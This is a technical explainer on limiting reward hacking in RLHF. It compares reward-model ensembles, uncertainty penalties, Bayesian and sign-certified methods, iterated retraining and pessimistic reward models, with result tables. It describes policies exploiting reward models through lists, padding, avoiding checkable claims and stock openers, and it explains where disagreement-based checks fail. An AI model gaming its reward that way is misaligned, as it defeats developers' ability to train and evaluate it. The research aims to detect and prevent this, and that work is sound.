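They also tested the two parts of the curve separately. Without the flattening above the threshold, the model's preference rate against the plain sum, counting ties as half, fell from 61 to 57 per cent for harmlessness but rose from 52 to 59 per cent for helpfulness. With the flattening but not the doubled penalty below the threshold, the rate fell to 57 per cent for harmlessness and 27 per cent for helpfulness, because the model often avoided answering. In this experiment, discounting already high rewards did little good by itself, and most of the benefit came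 from penalising low scores more heavily.

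## How do reward model ensembles limit exploitation, and where do they fail?

Adaptive weights depend on how high a reward is or how much it varies, but a developer can't tell from either whether the reward is right. An ensemble provides some evidence of whether it is. The developer trains several reward models to score the same quality and compares their scores for each response. If the scores differ widely, at least one model must be wrong, so a training method can treat disagreement as uncertainty and lower the reward.

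An ensemble of reward models limits exploitation when its members make different mistakes, because a response that one member scores too highly will probably get lower scores from the others. If all the members make the same mistake, their scores agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

### Three ways of combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three rules for turning the members' scores into one reward:

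- the mean of the scores
- the minimum, which is the lowest score any member gives
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement.

The last two are conservative because they score a response below its average when members disagree. Suppose five members score three responses to the same prompt. Response A is a good answer. Response B is weaker, but the fifth member badly overrates it. Response C is the worst, but all five members overrate it.

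| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| B | 1.5, 1.4, 1.6, 1.5, 5.0 | 2.20 | 1.40 | 1.22 |
| C | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.00 | 2.90 | 3.00 |

Between A and B, averaging selects B because one extreme score outweighs four modest ones. Both conservative rules select A. When C is added, all three rules select it because the ensemble members agree closely and the error can't be detected from their scores.

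The variance rule prefers A only if λ is above about 0.10, because B's mean is 0.2 higher than A's and its variance is 1.96 higher. Coste and colleagues used 0.5 for best-of-n and found that most reasonable values worked well. The right value depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so λ must be halved to keep the same preferences. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) avoid this by subtracting the standard deviation, which grows in proportion to the scores.

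Another problem is that a reward model's zero point is arbitrary and can differ between members and from prompt to prompt. If one member scores every response to a prompt 10 points lower than the others do, the minimum is always that member's score, and the other four have no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a small term to the reward model's training loss that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero. The mean doesn't need this correction, because an offset in one member changes every response's mean by the same amount.

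### The minimum as an adversary's choice of weights

An ensemble's reward can be written as a weighted sum, like a composite reward, except that the weights apply to different estimates of one quality instead of different aspects of a response. The mean gives each of five members a weight of 0.2. Now let an adversary choose the weights for each response, with no negative weights and a total of one, so as to make the sum as small as possible. Moving weight from a higher scorer to a lower one always reduces the sum, so the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest scorer:

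min over w of (w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ) = min(R₁, …, Rₖ),

where R₁ to Rₖ are the members' scores. For response B, all the weight goes to the second member, and the reward is 1.4.

The variance penalty is a milder reweighting. Expanding the formula shows that it gives member i a weight of

(1 − λ(Rᵢ − mean)) / k.

With λ = 0.5, the four members that give B modest scores have weights between 0.26 and 0.28, and the fifth has a weight of −0.08. A weight becomes negative when a member's score is more than 1/λ above the mean.

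Conservative rules also penalise good responses that only one member scores highly. If the fifth member were right and B were excellent, the variance rule would still give B a reward of 1.22, less than a response that every member scores at 1.4.

The headroom rule of Wang and colleagues also shifts weight from high scores to low ones, but on the assumption that a low reward means the policy has more to learn. Taking the minimum score across an ensemble instead rests on the assumption that the lowest score is the safest estimate. If the minimum were applied to a composite reward for accuracy and brevity, it would train the policy on whichever was worse in each response and would not detect an error in either reward.

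### Worst case for each response or for the whole policy

The adversary could instead choose one set of weights for the whole policy. The reward is then the lowest of the members' average scores across all the policy's responses. This reward is never lower than the average of each response's minimum score, because the adversary can no longer switch members from one response to the next.

Taking the lowest member score for each response can favour a different policy from taking the lowest member average across all of a policy's responses. Suppose an ensemble has five members and a policy writes five kinds of response equally often. Each kind exploits a different member, which scores it 5.0 while the other four score it 1.5. The minimum for every response is 1.5, but every member's average is (5.0 + 4 × 1.5)/5, or 2.2, so the lowest average is also 2.2. A policy whose responses all score 2.0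 with every member would rank higher under the per-response minimum but lower under the whole-policy average. The whole-policy version therefore misses exploitation that is spread evenly across members.

Taking the worst case over the whole policy also underestimates reward less when individual members score good responses too low. Suppose every response is good and four of the five members score it 3.0, but the other scores it 1.0, and each member is the low scorer equally often. Taking the minimum for each response gives 1.0. Each member's average across responses is 2.6, so the worst case for the whole policy is also 2.6, which is much closer to the truth.

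The whole-policy version maximises the lowest average, which is the same as maximising a number t under the constraint that every member's average is at least t. The adversary's weights are the Lagrange multipliers on those constraints.

### Members that differ only in their random seed

Coste and colleagues used the gold-reward design, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy. The five members of each ensemble shared the same pretrained model, data and settings, and differed only in the random seed, which changed the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training data. The researchers ran their main comparisons twice, once with clean preference labels and once with 25 per cent of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Several other tests, including those of ensemble size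 and reward model size, used only the noisy labels.

The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. Ensembles of 44-million-parameter models reached a final gold reward about 30 per cent higher than the average for single reward models. With noisy labels, the gain was up to about 75 per cent according to the results section, but up to 70 per cent according to the abstract. Averaging the members' rewards still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy, but neither conservative rule did.

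These gains were measured at the largest n. A single reward model that had already passed its peak would have done better at a smaller n, so the ensemble's advantage over a single model used at its best n is probably smaller.

In PPO without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing gold reward. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which significantly reduced gold reward. This is probably because a KL penalty discourages any movement away from the initial policy, whereas an ensemble discourages movement towards responses on which its members disagree. The ensemble removes some of the errors, so a smaller penalty is enough to handle the rest.

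Coste and colleagues found that increasing the ensemble from three members to four noticeably improved results, but a fifth usually added little. The gains remained with larger reward models or more data, including when the reward model was almost as large as the policy.

### Different seeds in pretraining

Most of a reward model's knowledge comes from the pretrained language model it is fine-tuned from, so ensemble members that share a pretrained model may misjudge unfamiliar responses in the same way. To test this, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5, an older Google language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. For each task, they then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

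On held-out comparisons, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They disagreed much more about responses that one of them had selected. Two reward models chose the same summary from 16 candidates 57 per cent of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 40 per cent if they did not. Ordinary test accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how a reward model will behave under optimisation.

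Ensemble members with the same pretraining also tend to make the same mistakes. When one of the largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick 2.21 points higher than a random summary. Other models with the same pretraining put the gain at 1.96 points, while models with different pretraining put it at only 1.68. If the 1.68 figure is closer to the true gain, scores from the models with the same pretraining reveal less than half of the overestimate.

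Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models that differed either in their pretraining seeds or only in their fine-tuning seeds. They measured how often a larger reward model scored the selected response higher than one from the initial policy.

| Reward used for selection (3B members) | Summaries, best of 64 | Helpful dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
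| Fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Pretraining seeds, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Overall, they found that the minimum performed worse than the other rules. The conservative rules did slightly better only with smaller members on the summaries, which they think suggests that random variation between members matters more there. This may also explain why the conservative rules helped so much in Coste and colleagues' main experiments, which used members with 44 million parameters and many mislabelled comparisons.

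The difference was larger in reinforcement learning, which moves the policy further than best-of-n does. The next table gives the larger reward model's score for dialogue policies trained against ensemble members with 220 million parameters each. Each column is a separate set of training runs, and the KL penalty weakens from left to right.

| Reward used for training | KL penalty 0.1 | KL penalty 0.05 | KL penalty 0.025 |
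|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tuning seeds, mean | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Pretraining seeds, mean | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

With a single reward model, quality was already falling when the penalty dropped from 0.1 to 0.05. With an ensemble whose members had different pretraining, quality was still improving at that point but fell with the next reduction. The ensemble delayed and reduced overoptimisation but did not prevent it. The same type of ensemble with larger members showed no decline on the same evaluator.

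The evaluator may score outputs too highly because it was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members. Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those data, as a judge. Ensembles still beat single reward models, but PaLM 2's ratings showed more overoptimisation in the policies trained with reinforcement learning.

### Patterns that every member rewards

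Policies trained against the ensembles produced responses with patterns that were far less common in the preference data. In helpful dialogue, about half the answers were lists, compared with roughly 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected answers in the data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the post. On a third task, which rewarded summaries for being factually consistent with a news article, the policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, leaving fewer specific claims that could contradict the article.

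Annotators slightly preferred longer summaries, and training exaggerated that preference. But lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the members must have learned to reward them in some other way, perhaps from their pretraining. Three of the five members produced policies that wrote lists in about half their answers, and so did the policy trained on the ensemble's mean. Eisenstein and colleagues used the mean for this analysis, so it doesn't show that the minimum would have failed on lists too. A conservative rule could do little about length or missing numbers, since every member pushed its policy in the same direction.

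A simple model shows why adding members has limited value. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part, s, and an independent part, u. The error of the mean of k members then has a variance of

Var(s) + Var(u)/k.

If the shared and independent parts of the error each have a variance of 1, the total error variance is 2 for a single model, 1.2 for the average of five, and never less than 1 for an ensemble of any size. If true quality also has a variance of 1 and all three are normally distributed, a response that scores one point above average is on average better in true quality by 0.33 points with one model, 0.45 with five, and at most 0.5 with any number. Pretraining the members differently also helps, because it makes more of the error independent. With a shared variance of 0.5 and an independent variance of 1.5, five members reduce the total to 0.8, which is below the first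 ensemble's limit of 1.

The disagreement between members depends only on u, so it can't be used to detect the shared error. This matters most for responses unlike the training data. If longer answers usually win in the preference data, all five members may extend that trend to answers far longer than any in the data, and give them similarly high scores without evidence. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two categories, but underestimate it far from their training data.

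### Disagreement as a warning sign

An ensemble can provide a signal that true quality has begun to fall, which training charts usually lack. When Coste and colleagues trained on the ensemble's mean reward with noisy labels, the variance between members rose by about two and a half times during training. Computing this variance requires no gold reward, so a developer could monitor it and investigate when it rises.

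Low disagreement between ensemble members is weaker evidence of quality when training penalises disagreement. With a variance penalty of λ = 0.1, the variance rose by only about 20 per cent. Some of this improvement was real, because the gold reward was also higher. But the penalty also favours responses on which all the members are wrong in the same way. If the proxy reward levels off while the members continue to agree, true quality may therefore be rising, flat or falling.

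### Cheaper ensembles and weight averaging

Five reward models require roughly five times the memory and computation of one. One way to reduce both is to give a single language model several output layers, one for each ensemble member. Another is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra parameters for each member and leaves the original model unchanged. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on merging specialised reward models, describes a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles that differed only in their output layers. This fits the pattern with pretraining seeds, since members that share more of their parameters are less likely to make different mistakes.

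Weight averaging reduces an ensemble to one model. In WARM, a method by Ramé and colleagues, the developer fine-tunes several reward models and averages their parameters. The averaged model's score is exactly the mean of the individual scores if the models differ only in a linear output layer, but only approximates it if they differ throughout. According to *UMM-RM*, averaging makes a reward model more reliable on responses unlike its training data.

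A weight-averaged model gives only one score, so a developer can't measure disagreement between members, take the minimum or apply a variance penalty. If the averaged model behaved like the mean, it would give response B 2.2 and still prefer it to A. Weight averaging reduces the independent part of the error, as the mean does, but doesn't show when that error is large. Eisenstein and colleagues note that earlier work on weight averaging and LoRA ensembles had covered only members with the same pretraining.

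### Estimating uncertainty from one reward model

A reward model's last step is simple. The network turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called the embedding e, and the output layer multiplies it by a list of weights φ to get the score. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate how far φ might be wrong for a given response. Their measure is

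U = b √(eᵀM⁻¹e),

where b sets the overall size of the uncertainty and the matrix M summarises the embeddings of all the responses in the preference data. U is small when the data contain many responses in the same direction as e, and large when they contain few.

Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, M has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and b is 1. The preference data then contain much more information about the first dimension than the second. A response with embedding (1, 0) has an uncertainty of √(1/100), or 0.1, while one at (0, 1) has an uncertainty of √(1/4), or 0.5. Tripling the first embedding to (3, 0) raises its uncertainty to 0.3. Unlike disagreement within an ensemble, this measure grows as a response's embedding moves further from the origin, even if every plausible reward model would give the response a high score.

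The measure assumes that the embedding contains the right information and that only the final weights are uncertain, and the mathematical bound behind it assumes an infinitely wide network. If long answers are common in the preference data, length is a familiar direction in the embedding, so the measure assigns little uncertainty to the rewards for long answers even when the reward model has learned to overvalue length.

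AdvPO, the training method that Zhang and colleagues build on this measure, finds the worst plausible φ for the policy's average reward instead of penalising each response. It also compares the policy with a set of reference responses, such as the preferred answers in the preference data. If g is the policy's average embedding minus the average embedding of those references, the worst case lowers the policy's advantage over the references by

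b √(gᵀM⁻¹g).

AdvPO is less pessimistic than a method that penalises each response separately. Suppose the reference embeddings average zero and the policy produces responses with embeddings (0, 1) and (0, −1) equally often. A penalty on each response would subtract 0.5 every time. But any error in φ that overrates the first response underrates the second by the same amount, so the errors cancel in the average. g is therefore zero, and AdvPO subtracts nothing.

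Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama policies on human preferences and compared their method, AdvPO, with training on an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models. GPT-4 judged each pair of outputs twice, with the order reversed, and three human annotators judged the pairs where its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie. The AdvPO policy won 77 per cent of comparisons and lost 20 per cent on 100 summaries. On 200 dialogue prompts, it won 43 per cent and lost 30.5 per cent, with the rest tied.

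That comparison changed several things at once, including the use of reference responses, which AdvPO had and the ensemble method did not. Without them, AdvPO won 17 per cent of summary comparisons against the full method and lost 74 per cent, so much of the gain on that task came from the references. A narrower comparison kept the penalty on each response and replaced only the ensemble's variance with the new uncertainty measure. The new measure still did better, winning 64 per cent to 26 on summaries and 39.5 per cent to 31 on dialogue.

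That comparison was between one 7-billion-parameter reward model and an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models. It suggests that, for a fixed amount of memory, one larger reward model with a good uncertainty estimate can do better than several smaller ones. It doesn't show that the single model would do better than an ensemble of 7-billion-parameter models. In a separate experiment, increasing the ensemble from three 3-billion-parameter models to five did not fix its poor uncertainty estimates on summaries.

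### A probability distribution over rewards

A Bayesian reward model replaces fixed scores with probability distributions. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, write the reward as a sum of factors,

r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θₖΦₖ.

Each θ measures how strongly a particular response shows a factor, and each Φ is the weight that factor has for all responses. Both are non-negative, and the model learns a distribution for each. Uncertainty in θ can therefore represent ambiguous human preferences, and uncertainty in Φ can represent doubt about what people value in general.

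The model is built on the assumption that most factors have weights close to zero, and training moves a weight away from zero only if doing so helps to explain the comparisons. Suppose three factors happen to correspond to accuracy, clarity and length, with weights of 2, 1 and 0.5. A long, poor answer with strengths of 0.5, 0.8 and 3.0 on these factors gets a reward of 3.3, almost half of it from length. If people's choices can be predicted without the length factor, training shrinks its weight to zero and the reward falls to 1.8.

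Duan and colleagues report that this method substantially reduces overoptimisation and makes the reward model more reliable on unfamiliar responses. It is meant to remove misleading features directly, whereas an ensemble relies on its members disagreeing about them. This works only if other factors explain the comparisons well enough. If annotators consistently chose longer answers, length would help predict their choices, so the model would tend to keep using it.

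### Whether an update points the right way

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann et al., 2026) focuses on reward errors that change the sign of a response's advantage. An error does the most damage when it turns a negative advantage positive, because training then makes a bad response more likely. The paper's method, SignCert-PO, calculates the smallest change to the reward model's output weights that would flip the sign of a response's advantage.

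They use a version of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Let A be a response's advantage, and let D be the distance between its embedding and the group's average embedding. If the output weights change by an amount of size ε, the advantage changes by at most εD. The smallest change that can reverse its sign is therefore

Δ = |A| / D.

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose ε is 0.2 and two responses each have an advantage of 1, but lie at distances of 2 and 10 from the group's average. Dividing advantage by distance gives Δ values of 0.5 and 0.1, so the multipliers are 0.6 and −1. Training reinforces the first response less than usual and makes the second less likely, even though the reward model scored them equally. The method sets ε for each batch so that a chosen fraction of responses, between 10 and 50 per cent in the experiments,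 have Δ below ε and their updates are reversed.

This method also uses reweighting, but it weights responses instead of rewards. Ono and colleagues prefer it to taking the worst case over the policy's average reward, which in their analysis corrects every response by the same amount, however reliable its score. Zhang and colleagues worry instead that penalising each response is too pessimistic. The earlier examples support both concerns. A worst case over the average misses errors spread across responses, while taking the worst case for each response separately adds up risks that could not all occur together.

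Ono and colleagues used gold models to compare these methods on summaries and general instructions. Their ensemble had three members, each smaller than the single reward model to keep the total size similar, and it penalised disagreement between members. The table shows the percentage of responses that the gold model preferred to a reference response.

| Task and policy | Before training | Single reward model | Ensemble | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
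|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

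The ensemble did worse than a single reward model on all four summary tests. It did better on instructions, but only because the single reward model made the policy worse. The ensemble's policies finished within about a point of where they started, so the penalty had prevented harm without really improving them. The ensemble's use of smaller reward models does not fully explain the poor results, since an ensemble of three full-sized models scored only 5.9 per cent with Pythia 1B.

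These results are much less favourable than those of Coste and colleagues, although Ono and colleagues tested a similar rule. They used three members instead of five and a different training algorithm, and most of their ensemble results come from a single run. They were also testing a competing method. The policies in both these and the earlier ensemble tests are small by current standards, so none of the experiments shows how well ensembles work with a large current model.

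SignCert-PO had clearer success, although it too needed a KL penalty. With a penalty of 0.001, its gold reward collapsed, as it did under ordinary training. At the penalty used in the main test with Pythia 1B, the proxy's agreement with the gold model on pairs of the policy's own responses stayed around 60 per cent. Under ordinary training, it fell towards the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

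Much of SignCert-PO's 39-point lead over the single reward model in that test came from avoiding a late decline. Ordinary training with the single model peaked at a win rate of 55.8 per cent and then fell to 21.0, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1 and finished at 60.0. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have recovered most of the difference, but finding that peak required the gold reward.

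## What does retraining the reward model achieve that reweighting does not?

Reweighting can only recombine rewards that the developer already has. Suppose a composite reward is a weighted sum of a helpfulness score and a clarity score, and both reward models overrate padding. A concise answer scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.5 for clarity, while a padded version scores 2.0 and 0.8. The padded version has the higher total for any positive weights. If only one of the models overrated padding, some weights would put the concise answer first, but the developer couldn't tell from the scores which model to trust.

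Retraining adds new information. If an annotator compares the two answers and picks the concise one, training the helpfulness model on that comparison pushes it towards reversing its ranking of them.

What a reward model learns depends on which policy wrote the responses that annotators compare. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that if the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, even unlimited comparisons of the initial policy's responses may not lead to the best policy. Suppose quality rises with length up to 200 words and then falls, but the reward model can only learn a straight line. Comparisons of answers between 50 and 150 words will always produce a rising line, and the model can learn a falling line only from comparisons of longer answers.

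### One cycle of iterated RLHF

Iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (iterated RLHF) collects those comparisons by repeating the whole training procedure:

1. The current policy writes two responses to each prompt in a set.
2. Annotators pick the better response in each pair.
3. The developer trains a new reward model on these comparisons, with or without those from earlier cycles.
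4. The developer optimises a policy against the new reward model, starting from either the initial policy or a later one.

The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the initial policy's responses mostly earn low rewards, so the first reward model becomes unreliable at the high rewards training is meant to reach. It describes the iterated procedure as effective but expensive and slow.

### Four cycles in simulation

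Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four cycles of RLHF on instructions from AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating human feedback. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the preference labels and served as the gold standard. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each cycle, they collected comparisons for 1,000 instructions, then trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps with a very small KL penalty. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

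In the first cycle, the gold reward collapsed once KL passed about 200 nats, falling below zero. By the fourth cycle, policies restarted from the initial policy kept a positive gold reward even at high KL, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards had narrowed. The researchers compared several ways of carrying information from one cycle to the next.

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest cycle only; a fixed-size sample from all cycles; all data so far | Keeping all the data gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
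| Reward function | Newest model; mean or minimum of all models so far; one model with averaged parameters | With 70-million-parameter models, combining them brought little benefit; with larger ones, the mean and minimum came close to keeping all the data |
| Starting policy | Initial policy; latest policy; a blend of two policies' parameters | The initial policy was the most reliable |

Keeping all the data also gives later reward models more comparisons to train on. The fourth had 4,000 and the first had 1,000, and Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than guessing. But reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first one, so the source of the responses must matter too.

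In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, using a larger reward model to simulate human choices. One method collected all its comparisons from the initial policy. Another retrained the reward model and policy after every 400 batches of 64 prompts, then collected the next comparisons from the new policy. The second method reached a much higher win rate with the same number of labels.

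### Why the gains level off

In the AlpacaFarm experiments, improvements became small after about three cycles, and some overoptimisation remained after four. Part of it was not visible in average scores. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, the difference still grew at high KL in every cycle. A policy can therefore still produce responses outside the range that the newest labels cover.

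Further cycles need not lead to a stable reward model, one that would stay the same if the developer optimised a policy against it and then retrained it on the results. The relevant theorem guarantees convergence only if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes a small change in the policy's responses. PPO can turn a small change in the reward model into a large change in the policy, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The levelling off after three cycles was observed in small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

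Restarting from the initial policy removes the exploits the policy has learned, but it also discards the real improvements. The policy has to relearn them within each cycle's 6,000 steps, which limits how far it can develop.

Continuing from the latest policy preserves both its improvements and the damage from overoptimisation. In the experiments, those policies overoptimised again in the second cycle and their responses became less varied. Their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth cycles. The blended policy, which lies between the start and end points of the previous cycle, improved steadily on average, but the worst runs did not recover. Wolf and colleagues think that with more cycles it might match or outperform restarting, especially with larger reward models.

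### New exploits after retraining

Correcting known exploits may lead the policy to learn others. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as a clinical counsellor against a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The counsellor's score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of counselling conversations, rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. By the end of training, about 60 per cent of its replies to test conversations began with "Okay".

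The researchers listed 20 behaviours that the reward model seemed to favour too much. They added about 15,000 pairs of responses to the original 30,000 or so, and in each new pair they marked a response that showed a listed behaviour as worse than one that showed none. The MindEval score of a policy trained against the new reward model rose and fell in the same way, but the policy mostly used different exploits.

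No human judged the new pairs, so this was not a full test of iterated RLHF. Each preferred response also had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, so the new data followed that model's scoring on everything not on the list. Accuracy on held-out comparisons barely changed, from 78.48 to 78.61 per cent.

Baldo and colleagues recommend adding penalties during training instead. Every five steps, a language model reviews 32 recent responses and can add a penalty for a behaviour that seems to earn undeserved reward. A second model checks every response and subtracts 0.5 for each penalty that applies. The MindEval score peaked at 3.92 with this method and averaged 3.84 late in training, compared with 3.69 and 3.39 for the reward model alone. The model that proposed the penalties was also the benchmark's judge, but a different judge, Kimi K3, also gave the method a higher score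 late in training, 4.05 to 3.59.

Like retraining, this approach brings in outside information, but from other language models instead of people. It can penalise a behaviour only after that behaviour has appeared in the policy's responses.

### Updating the reward model from the policy's hidden states

Retraining a whole reward model at every step would take too much computation. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang and colleagues update only a small part of it. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model both the text and the hidden states from the policy's last layer, which are the numbers that layer computes for each token.

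A small attention module condenses the hidden states into a summary, which R2M blends with the reward model's embedding of the response. At first the blend contains only the embedding, and the summary's share grows during training. After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and treats the higher-scoring one as preferred. It trains the attention module and the output layer on these pairs and leaves the rest of the reward model unchanged. An extra term in the loss spreads out bunched scores within a group.

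RLOO is a relative of GRPO that compares each response with the average of the others in its group. Adding R2M to RLOO raised Llama 3 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following, from 30.2 to 38.2 per cent, or from 28.4 to 34.5 per cent after correcting for answer length. On summaries, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model improved from 75.3 to 81.6 per cent. The hidden states contributed to these gains, since replacing them with random noise lowered the length-corrected figure to 25.4 per cent, below the 28.4 per cent of ordinary RLOO.

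R2M's main weakness is that its labels come from its own scores. If it scores a padded answer 3 and a concise one 1, it labels the padded answer as preferred and is then trained to widen the gap. A simpler version updated only the output layer from the reward model's original scores, without hidden states. This raised the length-corrected win rate to 31.0 per cent on general instructions, but lowered the win rate on summaries to 66.9 per cent, well below ordinary RLOO.

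The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that self-generated rewards often fail without outside human preference data. It also describes a risk that a policy and a reward model that adapt to each other will settle on a less obvious form of reward hacking. R2M adapts the reward model as the policy moves into new regions, but it collects no human judgements of the responses there.

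### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) presents PET, a method that also avoids collecting new labels. It lowers the scores of responses that the reward model rates highly without enough support from the data.

PET starts with an ordinary reward model and uses it to pick the best of 64 responses from the initial policy. It then adjusts the reward model to reduce

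(average score of picked responses − average score of reference responses) + β × (loss on the original comparisons).

PET repeats the selection with the adjusted reward model, so it also lowers the score of any response that now ranks highest. The loss on the original comparisons prevents PET from lowering every score. With the paper's setting of β = 10, lowering the score gap by one point is worthwhile only if it raises the comparison loss by less than 0.1. A response that resembles many preferred responses in the data therefore keeps most of its score.

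The researchers tested PET on summarising Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1 billion parameters as both the policy and the reward model. A larger language model compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones.

| Reward model and PPO setting | Win rate | KL from initial policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with KL penalty | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary, without KL penalty | 7.2% | 192.6 |
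| Pessimistic, with KL penalty | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic, without KL penalty | 40.8% | 114.0 |

PET made the KL penalty unnecessary, but its best policy scored only 0.6 points higher than ordinary PPO with a penalty. The gains were clearer in best-of-64 sampling, which improved from 32.0 to 39.2 per cent, and on a task of writing positive film reviews, where PPO with PET scored 98.3 against 91.8 for ordinary PPO with a penalty.

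The main weakness is that pessimism lowers the reward for new kinds of answers that the original comparisons don't cover, whether they are excellent or exploits. The method's theoretical guarantee is similarly limited, because it only ensures performance comparable to that of policies the preference data cover. New human labels could distinguish the excellent answers from the exploits.

### When to retrain

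Researchers have tested fixed schedules more than any other trigger for retraining. Wolf and colleagues retrained after every 6,000 PPO steps, and Asghari and colleagues after every 400 batches of comparisons. Asghari and colleagues report that shorter intervals help more but require more computation, because each cycle trains new models from scratch. Their online method avoids training from scratch by updating the existing reward model and policy after every batch. *CoRe* (2026) takes a similar approach to video generation, continually refitting the reward model on the generator's current samples.

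Frequent updates do not guarantee stability. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. They prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to the signal that reinforces each response. With that change and a better choice of which responses to compare, fewer than 20,000 labels matched the result of 200,000 labels on the initial policy's responses. The labels were simulated, and the same simulator judged the results.

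None of these works tests a rule that retrains the reward model when KL reaches a threshold. PET's results suggest that such a rule would be unreliable, since one policy did well at a KL of 114 while ordinary PPO can overoptimise at much lower values. A rise in KL shows that the policy has moved, but not whether the reward model scores the new responses accurately.

Disagreement between reward models is more closely related to error, although it misses errors that the models share. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends monitoring disagreement, score distributions, and responses with high rewards but weak independent support. It presents these as warning signs and does not test them as triggers. Asghari and colleagues use disagreement to choose what to label. For each prompt, their method generates 16 responses and requests a label for the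 pair on which 100 small reward networks disagree most. The reward model still updates after every batch, regardless of disagreement.

A drop in fresh human ratings would be the most direct evidence that quality has fallen, but none of these works tests it as a trigger either. Detecting a drop would also be expensive. If the policy's win rate against a fixed reference fell from 60 to 55 per cent, a developer would need about 780 ratings before the drop and another 780 after it for the difference to be twice its standard error. Each set would be close in size to the 1,000 comparisons that Wolf and colleagues used to retrain in each cycle. A developer could add the ratings to the reward model's training data, but would then need new ones to evaluate the result independently.

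Before switching to a retrained reward model, a developer can check what it will encourage. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) recommends sampling about 16 responses per prompt from the current policy and scoring them with both the old and new models. The developer then calculates how the change in score varies with a property such as length. Suppose the scores of responses with 100, 200, 300 and 400 words change by 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3 points. The covariance between length and the change in score is −25, so the new model should favour shorter responses than the old one did.

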